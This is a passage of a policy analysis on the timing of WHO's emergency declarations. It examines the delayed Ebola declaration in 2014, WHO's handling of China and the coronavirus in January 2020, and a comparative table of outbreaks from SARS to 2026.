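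But the senior staff in Africa were right to favor a declaration in June, and their colleagues in Geneva talked them out of it. A weak regional office is therefore a poor explanation for the last two months of delay.

Fear of another false alarm probably played some part too. WHO had declared its first PHEIC over the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than expected, and critics accused it of raising a false alarm. WHO was still willing to declare an emergency over polio in May 2014, but the world had nearly eradicated polio, and few governments would have called that declaration unnecessary.

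Honest misjudgement seems enough to explain why WHO did not declare an emergency in April and most of May. It is not enough to explain the delay from early June. By then the case count had broken the record, staff in Africa wanted a declaration, and the people advising against it gave reasons that had little to do with the evidence.

### What two panels concluded

WHO's Executive Board, a committee of member states, asked for an outside assessment in January 2015, and Chan appointed the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel in March. People usually call it the Stocking panel, after its chair, Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam in Britain. Its members read existing reports, met senior WHO staff, governments and aid organisations, and visited WHO's Africa office and the three worst-affected countries. The panel published its final report in July (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015).

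The panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. It wrote that a PHEIC calls for independent and courageous decisions by the Director-General and the secretariat, and that these were absent in the early months. The causes it listed included late understanding of the outbreak, unreliable reporting, conflicting case definitions, worries about trade, the criticism over H1N1 and reluctance to challenge governments. It did not rank them, so the list does not show how much of the delay was due to politics.

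The panel also noted that experienced staff had sent warnings to headquarters. It wrote that either the warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognise their significance. The AP documents suggest that some leaders may instead have understood the warnings but thought the drawbacks of a declaration were too great. The panel came close to saying this elsewhere, when it described "a hope that the crisis could be managed by good diplomacy".

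The panel's criticism of the delay is more credible because one might expect the panel to go easy on Chan. She chose its members, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response* quotes Stocking as saying that the panel treated its work as a learning exercise and had not set out to blame anyone. This approach also means that the panel had little interest in who decided what on which day.

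The other panel was independent of WHO. The Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set it up to add an analysis from universities and civil society to the official reviews. Harvard-LSHTM Independent Panel's *Independent Panel of Global Experts Calls for Critical Reforms* (2015) lists 19 members, with Peter Piot, one of the discoverers of the Ebola virus, as chair. The panel reviewed four phases of the international response, according to CIDRAP's *Ebola review calls for reforms to boost global outbreak response*. One member came from MSF, WHO's loudest critic during the epidemic, so the panel had a link to one side of the dispute.

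Its co-chair, Ashish Jha, called the delay in sounding the alarm "the most egregious failure". He said that people at WHO knew by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control. That is a fair description of Ndihokubwayo and Chungong, but it leaves out the lull in May, when their colleagues had some reason to think the outbreak was not getting out of control.

The panels differed most over who should declare an emergency. Stocking's panel wanted to leave the decision with the Director-General and add a lower level of alert, so that the Emergency Committee would meet sooner. Stocking told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that by the time of a full declaration "you're too far in". *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), the Harvard-London panel's report, proposed giving the decision to a standing committee that would be transparent and "politically protected".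 It also proposed that WHO publish lists of countries that delay reporting, and that funders compensate countries for the economic losses that early reporting might bring.

A standing committee would at least have weakened the June memo's argument, because a routine meeting is hard to describe as a hostile act. It would not have uncovered Guinea's missing cases. Another objection is that WHO already had the powers it needed, since Chan could have convened the committee in June without any state's permission. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) criticised WHO for failing to use authority that the IHR already gave it.

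### What an earlier declaration could have changed

By the end of the epidemic, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths. The published estimates of what earlier action would have achieved are about treatment and other control measures, so they don't show how many of these cases and deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented.

In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues estimated that added treatment beds prevented about 56,600 infections, including unreported ones, in 12 districts between June 2014 and February 2015, and that opening the same beds four weeks earlier would have prevented another 12,500. They fitted a model of the epidemic to reported cases, then ran it again without the added beds. In the model, infectious people who seek care go into a treatment bed if one is free, and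 otherwise stay at home and continue to infect others. A separate transmission rate, which can change over time, accounts for everything apart from beds, such as safer burials and more cautious behaviour.

Both figures depend heavily on the share of infected people who came forward, which the researchers assumed was 60%. At 40%, their estimate for the beds falls to 29,200, and at 80% it rises to 148,000.

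Kellerborg, Brouwer and van Baal (2020), in *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak*, modelled what would have happened if the whole package of international measures in Sierra Leone had started before 1 October 2014. Starting four weeks earlier would have prevented 10,257 cases and 8,835 deaths in their median run, though the middle half of the runs ranged from about 4,400 to 18,800 cases prevented. They credited the measures with the entire decline after 1 October, which probably overstates the benefit of acting early. They also ignored spread between districts, which has the opposite effect.

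Estimating the harm of a late declaration from these numbers requires knowing how soon a declaration brings help. In 2014, President Obama announced the deployment of 3,000 American troops 39 days after Chan's declaration, and the UN mission's measures in Kellerborg's model start 54 days after it. If a declaration on 10 June had set off the same response at the same speed, help would have arrived 59 days sooner.

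An earlier declaration might not have sped up the response. Rich governments might have ignored one in June, when no infected traveller had flown to Nigeria and no infected American had gone home for treatment. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that "the overall response slowed down" after the declaration as countries restricted travel, according to Global News' *Emails*. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor, thought Aylward's reasoning contradictory, since it implies that there is never any point in declaring an emergency. A later AP investigation, which KFF summarised, found that WHO and others struggled to organise a decisive response even after the declaration.

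Kamwa's argument is stronger, if only because help could have mattered even if it came less than 59 days sooner. In a simpler version of their model, Kellerborg and colleagues found that starting help one day earlier would have prevented about 500 cases in Sierra Leone. At that rate, a June declaration that brought help a week sooner would have prevented something like 3,500 cases there. Getting patients to hospital a day sooner would have prevented about 3,700, so an earlier alarm that brought no beds or ambulances would have achieved far less.

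### Fear of weak states

WHO's delay in 2014 suggests that fear of powerful states is not the only reason secretariats delay alarms. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the poorest countries and could not threaten WHO's budget. Nothing in the leaked messages suggests that a large contributor opposed a declaration on their behalf, and the United States had put its own disease agency on an emergency footing a month before WHO declared.

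The affected governments had other leverage over WHO, which needed their permission to work and their ministries' figures, consistent with the access-for-silence account. A weak state can also find allies when it complains about sovereignty, as Guinea did in 1970. That year, Director-General Marcolino Candau reported a cholera outbreak there that the government had not notified to WHO, and member states rebuked him for breaking the rules then in force. The 2005 IHR removed that legal obstacle, but WHO officials in 2014 could still expect governments to side with one another.

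Habit may have influenced WHO's officials as much as any calculation about Guinea. If Tomori is right that WHO promoted people who deferred to local authorities, then by 2014 many of its managers would have avoided a confrontation with almost any health ministry. The Ebola case therefore can't show how WHO behaves when the host state is a great power, but it does show that WHO's officials could persuade themselves not to raise an alarm even when the host states had very little power over them.

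### The reforms that followed

Most of the reforms gave WHO more capacity to respond. In 2015 member states agreed to create a contingency fund, with a target of $100 million, and a reserve of emergency health workers. Chan announced that she would merge WHO's outbreak and emergency departments into a single programme. In 2011 a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had already recommended a similar fund and workforce, but states had done little about it.

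States were less willing to give WHO money they could not take back. Their compulsory dues covered less than a quarter of its budget, and most of the rest was voluntary money that donors earmarked. Chan had asked for a 5% increase in dues but had to drop the request to get agreement on a larger overall budget. The extra money was voluntary, so donors kept their leverage. Stocking's panel had also recommended that WHO's representative in each country have "an independent voice" and the Director-General's full support when a government objects. This costs nothing, but it depends on the Director-General's willingness to stand up to governments.

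Reformers made the least progress in changing how emergencies are declared. WHO (2015) promised that a review committee would consider the intermediate alert, but states still had not adopted one when they amended the IHR in 2024, nor had they created the politically protected committee. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, argued that WHO would keep running into trouble because it asks experts to make partly political decisions, and he proposed procedures that would force dissent into the open. When Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus succeeded Chan in July 2017, he had a bigger emergency programme than she'd had in 2014, and like her, he alone had the power to declare an emergency.

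## The new coronavirus, January 2020: recordings, committee statements and inquiries

WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Tedros declared a PHEIC 30 days later. Chan had taken 138 days to declare one for Ebola. But the new coronavirus spread much faster than Ebola, and this time the host state was a great power. Critics, including President Trump, accused WHO of helping China hide the outbreak. Recordings of WHO's internal meetings, which leaked within months, fit neither that accusation nor China's claim that it had shared everything promptly.

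### The first signal and the withheld genome

News of the outbreak reached WHO by three routes on 31 December 2019, none of them a formal notification from China's government. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry that WHO's member states had requested, describes all three. Wuhan's health commission had sent hospitals two urgent notices the day before, and a Chinese business outlet reported on one of them. Taiwan's disease-control agency saw the press coverage and emailed WHO to ask about it. WHO's monitoring system found a machine translation of the article on ProMED, a website for disease alerts. That afternoon, WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan about 27 cases.

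WHO's regional office asked China for more information on 1 January and requested verification under the IHR on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed WHO on 44 cases that day. China met the 24-hour deadline if it ran from the second request, but was about a day late if it ran from the first. Whether China met the deadline doesn't matter much, because the reply contained so little information. About a week later Michael Ryan, WHO's chief of emergencies, complained to colleagues that he still had no breakdown of patients by age, sex or place.

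On 5 January, WHO alerted all governments through its restricted information site and published its first outbreak notice. By then, Chinese scientists knew far more about the virus than WHO did. Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) uses the leaked recordings, Chinese documents and dozens of interviews to trace what happened to the genome, which other countries needed to build tests and recognise the virus in their own patients.

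Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the new coronavirus's genome by 2 January. The next day, China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish without permission. By 5 January, two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai also had the full sequence. Zhang's team told the commission that the virus resembled SARS and "should be contagious through respiratory passages".

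Zhang's team published its sequence on 11 January. Edward Holmes, an Australian colleague, had persuaded Zhang to share it, according to *Covid-19 : il y a cinq ans, ces semaines cruciales* (Rosier, 2025). Health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory the next day, and the three government laboratories released their own sequences. About 600 people had caught the virus in the week since all three had finished sequencing it, roughly tripling the total number of infections.

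The Chinese authorities may have had more than one reason for the delay. Officials said they wanted safe laboratories and matching results from several teams. Others, including Li Yize, a coronavirus researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that researchers at China's disease-control agency wanted the credit for publishing first. During the delay, other countries could not use the data. Airport staff in Thailand stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan on 8 January, and a university team had part of her virus's genome a day later. The team found nothing to compare it with until Zhang published. It then found a perfect match, and Thailand told WHO the same day.

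### Statements on human-to-human spread

On 5 January WHO said that preliminary information from China showed no evidence of significant spread between people. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist at WHO, told a press briefing that limited spread was "certainly possible". Hours later, WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of spread between people. WHO's regional office reported limited spread on 19 January. The next day Zhong Nanshan, who had led a Chinese expert team to Wuhan, confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people.

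The tweet of 14 January looks worse because WHO was passing on a reassurance that China's government no longer relied on. In a confidential teleconference that day, the country's top health official ordered officials to prepare for a pandemic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) describes how leaders kept playing down the danger in public during these preparations.

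Some of the Chinese experts were honestly mistaken about how easily the virus spread. Wuhan reported no new infections for nearly two weeks while officials censored doctors who warned of suspicious cases. An employee of the disease-control agency said that the lack of new cases, together with an unusual feature of the virus's surface protein, led some researchers to think that it did not spread easily. The censorship had misled scientists in Beijing as well as WHO. China could delay an alarm by suppressing evidence, without putting any pressure on WHO.

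By 17 January, WHO also had an estimate of the outbreak's size from researchers at Imperial College London, based on three infected travellers found in Thailand and Japan. Only about 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan, so three infections among travellers meant that many more people in the city had to be infected. The researchers put the number of people who had developed symptoms by 12 January at between 400 and 5,000, when China had admitted to about 40 cases. Simon Cauchemez, a modeller at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, told Rosier that the estimate meant the virus very probably spread between people.

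The Independent Panel thought WHO should have advised governments differently even without such an estimate. WHO had warned that spread between people was possible and told health workers how to protect themselves, but it based its advice on the balance of existing evidence. The Panel argued that with a new respiratory virus, WHO could have told governments to assume that people were infecting one another until the evidence showed otherwise. WHO could have done this without a committee or consultation with China, but it would have contradicted China's public statements, which may be one reason WHO did not do it.

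### The divided committee

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and again on 30 January.

| | 22–23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Other countries with cases | 4 | 18 |
| Committee's view | Divided | Nearly all for a PHEIC |

The first case count comes from WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), and the death count given with it comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The four countries WHO (2020) listed were Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Singapore. The United States also found a case on 21 January. A week after its first statement, WHO (2020) counted 83 cases outside China, including seven people who had not travelled in China, and reported person-to-person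 spread in three countries outside China. China then had 12,167 suspected cases in addition to its confirmed ones.

On the first day, committee members disagreed about whether the event was a PHEIC, and Tedros put off the decision overnight. They were still split on 23 January, the day China sealed off Wuhan, and asked to meet again within days. The committee only advises Tedros, so he could have declared an emergency anyway, but he chose not to and described the spread in China as "limited".

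Didier Houssin, the French professor who chaired the committee, has described the split twice. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Enclencher ou pas l’urgence de portée internationale*, published days after the meeting, he said half the members still thought the outbreak qualified as an international emergency. The committee had given weight to the small number of cases outside China and to the Chinese authorities' efforts to control the outbreak. Members had not known whether the closure of Wuhan meant that the epidemic had worsened in a way they had not heard about. A detailed briefing on Friday, the day after the meeting ended, reassured them.

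Five years later Houssin told Rosier that the 16 members were torn between the responsibility to warn and the fear of overreacting. Critics had accused WHO of overreacting to H1N1 and of raising the alarm too late over Ebola, so a member worried about WHO's reputation could have argued for or against declaring an emergency.

The committee could only recommend a PHEIC or not recommend one, which made the disagreement worse. A member who wanted to warn governments but thought a PHEIC premature had no option to vote for. In its statement, the committee complained about this limit and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level.

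All this is a reasonable explanation for the split. The members had poor data, and half of them concluded from the same figures that there was an emergency, which would be surprising if the case for one had been weak or if China had controlled the committee. The reasoning of those who opposed a declaration is still open to criticism. The legal definition includes the risk of international spread, and the exported cases in four countries, though few, were good evidence of that risk. The closure of Wuhan should also have made members more worried. Cauchemez recalled a "manifest disproportion" between so extreme a measure and the available data, and one obvious explanation was that the data were wrong.

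### The Beijing visit and the declaration

Tedros flew to Beijing with Ryan and other experts and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. His staff had drawn up a list of the data they wanted from China. During the trip, Tom Grein, who managed WHO's response to acute events, told an internal meeting that either "the floodgates open, or there's no communication". At the end of the trip, WHO announced that China would accept a team of international experts.

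The committee met two days later. The New York Times' *In Hunt for Virus Source, W.H.O. Let China Take Charge* (2020) reports that nearly every member favoured a declaration, except the Chinese delegate. Tedros announced the declaration that evening. In Rev's transcript (2020), he says the main reason was "what is happening in other countries", and that his greatest concern was spread to places with weaker health systems.

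Tedros may have waited to declare an emergency until he had secured access, or new evidence may have persuaded him. The order of events fits both explanations. In the same week, confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold and people had begun to infect one another in three other countries, which would have persuaded many honest doubters. We would need to know what Tedros and his senior staff privately thought on 22 January to tell which explanation is right, and the published excerpts from the recordings do not include anyone arguing for or against a declaration.

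### Private complaints and public praise

The recordings do contain a great deal of frustration with China, mostly from the second week of January. "We're going on very minimal information," Van Kerkhove said in one meeting. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said Chinese officials were giving WHO news "15 minutes before it appears" on state television. When The Wall Street Journal revealed on 8 January that scientists had identified a new coronavirus, Grein said WHO looked "doubly, incredibly stupid".

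Ryan wanted to "shift gears" and press China harder. He feared a repeat of SARS, when WHO had spent weeks asking for updates, and said that Congo had not behaved this way during its Ebola outbreak. He reminded colleagues that WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania four months earlier for withholding details about suspected Ebola. "We have to be consistent," he said, and warned that people would blame WHO if something went wrong.

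In public, WHO thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately". Tedros said on 23 January that China's pneumonia surveillance system had caught the outbreak, but The New York Times says the system had missed it. On 29 January he called China's commitment "incredible". At the press conference the next day, he called the speed with which China had detected the outbreak and shared the genome "very impressive, and beyond words", and praised its commitment to transparency (The American Interest, *Key Questions for the World Health Organization*, 2020). The Emergency Committee's statement also welcomed China's "commitment to transparency" (WHO, 2020).

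Some of the praise was sincere. WHO's experts thought Chinese scientists had done "a very good job" in finding and decoding the virus, and scientists elsewhere agreed that the work was astonishingly fast. The remarks about transparency and the genome are harder to defend, because WHO's staff had spent days asking for the sequence and had complained about what Tedros was now praising.

The recordings are limited evidence because nobody outside the Associated Press can check the context of the quoted lines. The news agency chose which passages to quote and, to protect its sources, would not give WHO the audio or transcripts. WHO officials declined to answer questions without them. But WHO did not say the quotations were false, and they are awkward for so many people that a one-sided selection seems unlikely.

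### What the praise was for, and what it obtained

The Associated Press concluded from the recordings that WHO's leaders praised China to coax more information out of it. Staff debated how to press for gene sequences and patient data without angering the authorities, because they feared losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. This matches the theoretical prediction that an organization will stay silent in exchange for access, except that WHO went further by praising China.

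The main objection to a tougher approach is that China might then have given WHO nothing. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health professor at the University of Sydney, said China might even have expelled WHO. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Bruce Aylward, by then a senior adviser to Tedros, argued that diplomacy was necessary and that WHO had treated every other hard-hit country the same way. Ryan's remark about Tanzania contradicts Aylward's claim of equal treatment.

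Most of what WHO obtained in January followed pressure from elsewhere. Chinese laboratories released the genome after Zhang had published it. On 15 January, just after WHO announced that a traveller in Thailand was infected, China agreed to a WHO visit to Wuhan, and the next day it gave WHO a fuller list of cases. The Associated Press says the news from Thailand had jolted Chinese officials. During the visit, on 20 and 21 January, the WHO team learned that more than a dozen doctors and nurses in one cluster had fallen ill, but it still could not get data on who had infected whom.

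Tedros's diplomacy deserves more credit for the international mission, which Xi agreed to on 28 January. The mission began on 16 February, more than two weeks after the declaration. The New York Times reports that WHO agreed beforehand that the team would not examine China's early response or the animal source of the virus. Six of the team's 25 members, three of them Chinese, spent about a day in Wuhan, where they visited two hospitals. The mission still brought back valuable information on the disease, how it spread and how China had slowed it. Tedros had also announced in January that China would share biological samples, but China never did.

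China does not seem to have become more open in general, even after weeks of public thanks. The French immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy recalled, in a book that Rosier quotes, that Chinese scientists answering by video at a meeting of experts in Geneva on 11 and 12 February were "extremely evasive".

So the praise gained WHO at most one useful but restricted visit. Nobody can say what WHO would have achieved by being blunter. The SARS precedent suggests that the risk of losing access was smaller than officials feared, though WHO depended less on China's data during that outbreak. WHO could also have said nothing about China's conduct instead of calling it transparent. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel at WHO, told The New York Times that the agency puts access first, and that if it does so "to the bitter end, you lose soft power".

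WHO's public praise of China grew warmer after 13 January, when WHO could begin to learn about the virus from other countries. If its motive was access to data, it should have become blunter instead. Either WHO thought Chinese data remained indispensable, which is plausible because nearly all the patients were in China, or officials were worried about something besides data.

### Allegations of direct pressure

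Two requests from China appear in the recordings. Chinese officials wanted to approve information before WHO passed it to other countries. Galea told colleagues that WHO could not agree, because that was "not respectful of our responsibilities". After the visit to Wuhan, he reported that China's key request was for help in telling the public about human-to-human spread "without causing panic". Any health ministry might ask for that, but the request was still about how to present bad news, and it reached WHO within a couple of days of the committee meeting.

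The New York Times makes the more serious claim that "intense lobbying, notably by China" came before the committee's decision of 23 January, and that China's ambassador in Geneva made clear that his country would see a declaration as a vote of no confidence. The sources are unnamed diplomats and health officials. The reporters interviewed more than 50 people and saw internal documents, but they do not say that any document records the ambassador's words.

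Tedros's speech declaring the emergency a week later may support the story. He insisted that the declaration was "not a vote of no confidence in China", and he seems to have been answering someone. But the newspaper published its account nine months after the speech, so the diplomats may have remembered the phrase from Tedros and attributed it to the ambassador.

In January 2020, Houssin told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the committee had not discussed politics and had no competence to do so. He was replying to Philippe Douste-Blazy, a former French health minister who blamed "enormous" pressure and had himself lost an election for Director-General. Houssin's denial and the lobbying story can both be true, because an ambassador would naturally approach Tedros and other governments, and the newspaper itself describes committee members as largely insulated from influence. China also used its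 right as a host state under the IHR to present data to the committee, and the data showed a situation under relative control.

Tedros's own words are better evidence that political costs entered into the decision than the anonymous accounts are. He said that a declaration has heavy repercussions that WHO must take into account, including how the international community perceives the affected countries and their citizens. Stigma against Chinese people was a real harm that a Director-General could reasonably want to avoid, but nothing in the legal definition makes a government's reputation relevant. His remark is similar to the June 2014 memo about Ebola, but he made it openly.

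American intelligence claims add little evidence of Chinese lobbying. Newsweek cited a CIA report that China had urged WHO not to declare an emergency, and Hasson (2020), writing for the Daily Caller News Foundation, quoted an unnamed senior intelligence official who said the same. These claims are consistent with the lobbying story, but both came from a government that was by then publicly fighting with WHO, and neither came with the underlying evidence.

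The best-known allegation is the weakest. In May 2020 the German magazine Der Spiegel, citing Germany's foreign intelligence service, reported that Xi had asked Tedros on 21 January to hold back information about human-to-human spread and delay a warning. The intelligence service declined to comment, ABC10 reported. In a statement reproduced by NZ Herald (2020), WHO said the two men did not speak that day and had never spoken by phone. This denial is specific enough that call records could disprove it.

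The magazine's account is also less credible because it is wrong about what was still secret on 21 January. Zhong had announced on national television the day before that people were infecting one another, and Xi had publicly called for the timely publication of information about the epidemic, so there was little left to withhold about human-to-human transmission. Xi could still have asked for a delay in the declaration.

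House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), a report by the committee's Republican minority, concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party's efforts to cover up the outbreak. It also points out that WHO and the party both changed their public accounts after an interim version of the report appeared. WHO's correction is embarrassing, but it concerns how WHO described events afterwards and is not evidence that anyone told WHO to delay.

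This evidence makes it likely that China told WHO it did not want a declaration. It is much less certain that this lobbying changed the outcome. Half the committee resisted it or never heard it, the other half had their own reasons to oppose a declaration, and the Director-General, who made the final decision, has not said what he would have done without the lobbying.

### What two inquiries concluded

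Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Liberia's president during the Ebola epidemic, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. By January 2021 the panel had reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted almost 100 interviews, according to its *Second report on progress* (2021). It also received submissions from governments, academics and citizens. It could not compel a government to hand over records or make an official testify, so what it learned about decisions in Beijing depended on what China chose to provide.

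In that January report, the Panel wrote that it was "not clear why the committee did not meet until the third week of January" (quoted in TheJournal.ie, 2021), or why the committee could not agree at first. The Panel's final report in May concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, but still did not explain the late meeting. Its account of the declaration also does not mention the lobbying that The New York Times had reported six months earlier.

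The Panel gives little reasoning on the criteria. Just before its conclusion, it sets out the test for when a state must notify WHO of an event, which requires any two of four conditions. That test is easier to meet than the legal definition of a PHEIC, whose three parts the Panel does not go through. Its conclusion is still sound, because a new virus related to SARS was extraordinary, it had reached at least four other countries, and those countries needed common advice on testing and travellers.

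The Independent Panel called the IHR "a conservative instrument" that holds back rapid action. The IHR Review Committee, experts WHO convened under the treaty, also reported in 2021. But according to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the committee put more of the blame on how governments and WHO had applied the rules than on how the rules were written.

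Each account is right about part of January. The IHR allowed Tedros to convene the committee earlier than he did, and to declare an emergency when it was split, so the rules do little to justify the date of the declaration. The rules may explain the withheld data, however. Ryan told colleagues that China was providing the minimum that international law required and that there was little WHO could do about it. If he was right, a state can withhold outbreak data from other countries for two weeks without clearly breaking the treaty, and better compliance would not have solved the problem.

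Neither inquiry was designed to establish whether political pressure changed Tedros's mind. In its companion report, the Panel hoped that the world would take stock "without blame or rancour", an approach much like the Stocking panel's. This approach helps an inquiry win cooperation, but it leaves unanswered the question of who told whom to wait. The recordings might help answer it, but they remain with the journalists who obtained them.

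### What eight days cost

*WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (Cyprus Mail, 2021), which reports on the Panel's findings, says that "crucial time" was lost in the eight days between 22 and 30 January. Later Chinese data suggest that infections grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At that average rate, they would have roughly quadrupled in eight days. The number of confirmed cases rose much faster because testing was catching up with earlier infections.

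That growth should not be attributed to WHO. China closed Wuhan on 23 January without waiting for a declaration, and no WHO advice would have made it act more drastically. An earlier PHEIC could have helped mainly other countries, by giving them eight more days to prepare hospitals, test travellers and trace contacts. The effect would have depended on how many governments were waiting for WHO's declaration before they acted.

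The PHEIC declaration seems to have prompted few governments to act. The committee said on 30 January that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries put strong measures in place, but most did not. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that many governments took concerted action only in March, after WHO had begun to use the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning in the version of the IHR then in force. WHO first used it on 11 March, 41 days after the PHEIC, when 118,000 cases had been reported in 114 countries. The Panel said governments failed to act sooner because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure.

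Health Policy Watch's *‘The World Should Have Listened To WHO’ Says Director General Tedros* reports that Tedros later answered his critics by saying "the world should have listened" in January. That is a fair reply to governments that ignored the declaration and then blamed WHO for its timing. Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health at Edinburgh, similarly said that Senegal and Taiwan had acted before the declaration, while Britain, the United States and Italy ignored it. Eight days' difference in the date would probably have changed little for countries like these.

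Other governments might have used the time. Mircea Sofonea, a French epidemiologist, told Rosier that declaring an emergency would have made countries aware of the danger sooner. On 24 January, the day after the committee's meeting ended, France's health minister called the risk of the virus spreading "very low". She might have said so even if WHO had declared an emergency the day before, but it would have been harder.

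WHO probably lost more time before the committee met than during the eight days that followed. Zhang's centre warned China's health authorities on 5 January that the virus was likely to be infectious, and an official Chinese expert told the public on 20 January. China was responsible for most of that 15-day delay, though WHO could have told governments to assume the worst. Antoine Flahault, who directs the Institute of Global Health in Geneva, put the loss at 20 days.

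The declaration was also a muddled warning. Tedros urged countries to act immediately but advised against limiting travel and trade. In the same press conference, he congratulated China on its extraordinary measures to contain the outbreak. Asked whether governments had grasped the threat that day, Houssin told Rosier that it was "not obvious". A minister who preferred to wait could have heard the whole speech and concluded that China had the virus under control.

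## Emergencies compared, 2003 to 2026: timing and stated reasons

WHO took far longer to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa than over the new coronavirus in China, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of powerful states were the main cause of delay. Two outbreaks are too few to settle the matter, so the table lists the outbreaks that went to an Emergency Committee, along with SARS, which came before the PHEIC existed. By December 2026 WHO had declared nine PHEICs and decided against several others. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) gives many of the dates up to early 2020.

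| Event | Host state | Date WHO knew | Date declared | Days | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | China | 10 February 2003 | 12 March 2003 (global alert) | 30 | No committee existed |
| H1N1 influenza | United States, Mexico | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | Declare |
| MERS | Mainly Saudi Arabia | 22 September 2012 | Never | – | Against, over ten meetings |
| Polio | Pakistan and others | Long known | 5 May 2014 | – | Declare |
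| Ebola, West Africa | Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Declare |
| Zika | Brazil and others | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 | Declare |
| Yellow fever | Angola, Congo | January 2016 | Never | – | Against |
| Ebola, western Congo | Congo | 8 May 2018 | Never | – | Against |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against three times, then declare |
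| New coronavirus | China | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Split, then nearly all for |
| Mpox | Britain, then many others | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against, then split with most against |
| Mpox | Congo and neighbours | Long known | 14 August 2024 | – | Declare |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | Congo, Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | None beforehand, agreed on 19 May |

The kind of event that starts the count varies by row. For SARS the count starts when WHO asked China about an outbreak, and for Zika when WHO's office for the Americas published an alert about neurological disorders. For H1N1 it starts when the United States reported its first cases. Counting from Mexico's earlier report of an unexplained cluster of flu-like illness would give 13 days instead of seven.

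### SARS and the Toronto warning

*A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) notes that the regulations in force in 2003 dated from 1969 and covered only a short list of named diseases. SARS was not on the list, and the regulations did not explicitly empower WHO to warn travellers away from a city. Nevertheless, on 2 April, WHO under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. Brundtland also said publicly that China should have let WHO's experts help sooner.

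She had less to fear than most Directors-General. She had already announced that she would not seek a second term, so no government could punish her by voting for someone else. By April WHO also depended less on Beijing for information.

On 23 April WHO extended the travel warning to Beijing, the Chinese province of Shanxi and Toronto. Canadian officials were furious, and Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva to argue against the warning. On 29 April WHO announced that it was lifting the warning for Toronto. It had lasted six days, compared with 51 for Hong Kong's and 62 for Beijing's.

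Hong Kong and Beijing each had several times as many cases as Toronto, which may explain why WHO lifted its travel advice for Toronto first, though the decision looks like deference to a rich democracy. WHO said that new infections in Toronto had fallen and that the city had stopped exporting cases. This reassurance was wrong, though not obviously dishonest: the virus had spread unnoticed in Toronto's hospitals, where a second wave began in May. Canada's protest may have decided the date, but it is hard to know because the protest and the better figures arrived in the same week.

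The SARS episode counts against the idea that WHO needs strong legal powers before it will confront a powerful state. WHO had almost no such powers in 2003, yet it criticised China more openly then than it did in 2020, when it had the powers that states added to the IHR after SARS.

### H1N1 and the charge of crying wolf

The first PHEIC was also the fastest in the table. The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Chan declared the emergency the same day. The United States, WHO's largest contributor, was one of the two host states, but it had no interest in keeping the outbreak quiet and declared its own public health emergency the next day.

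Governments resisted the declaration of a pandemic more than they resisted the PHEIC. At the time, WHO graded influenza on a separate six-phase scale, in which phase 6 meant a full pandemic. Some governments had signed contracts that would oblige them to buy vaccine once WHO declared phase 6. At WHO's annual assembly in May, Britain, Japan and other states urged Chan to consider how severe the disease was before she raised the phase. She waited until 11 June to declare phase 6, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases.

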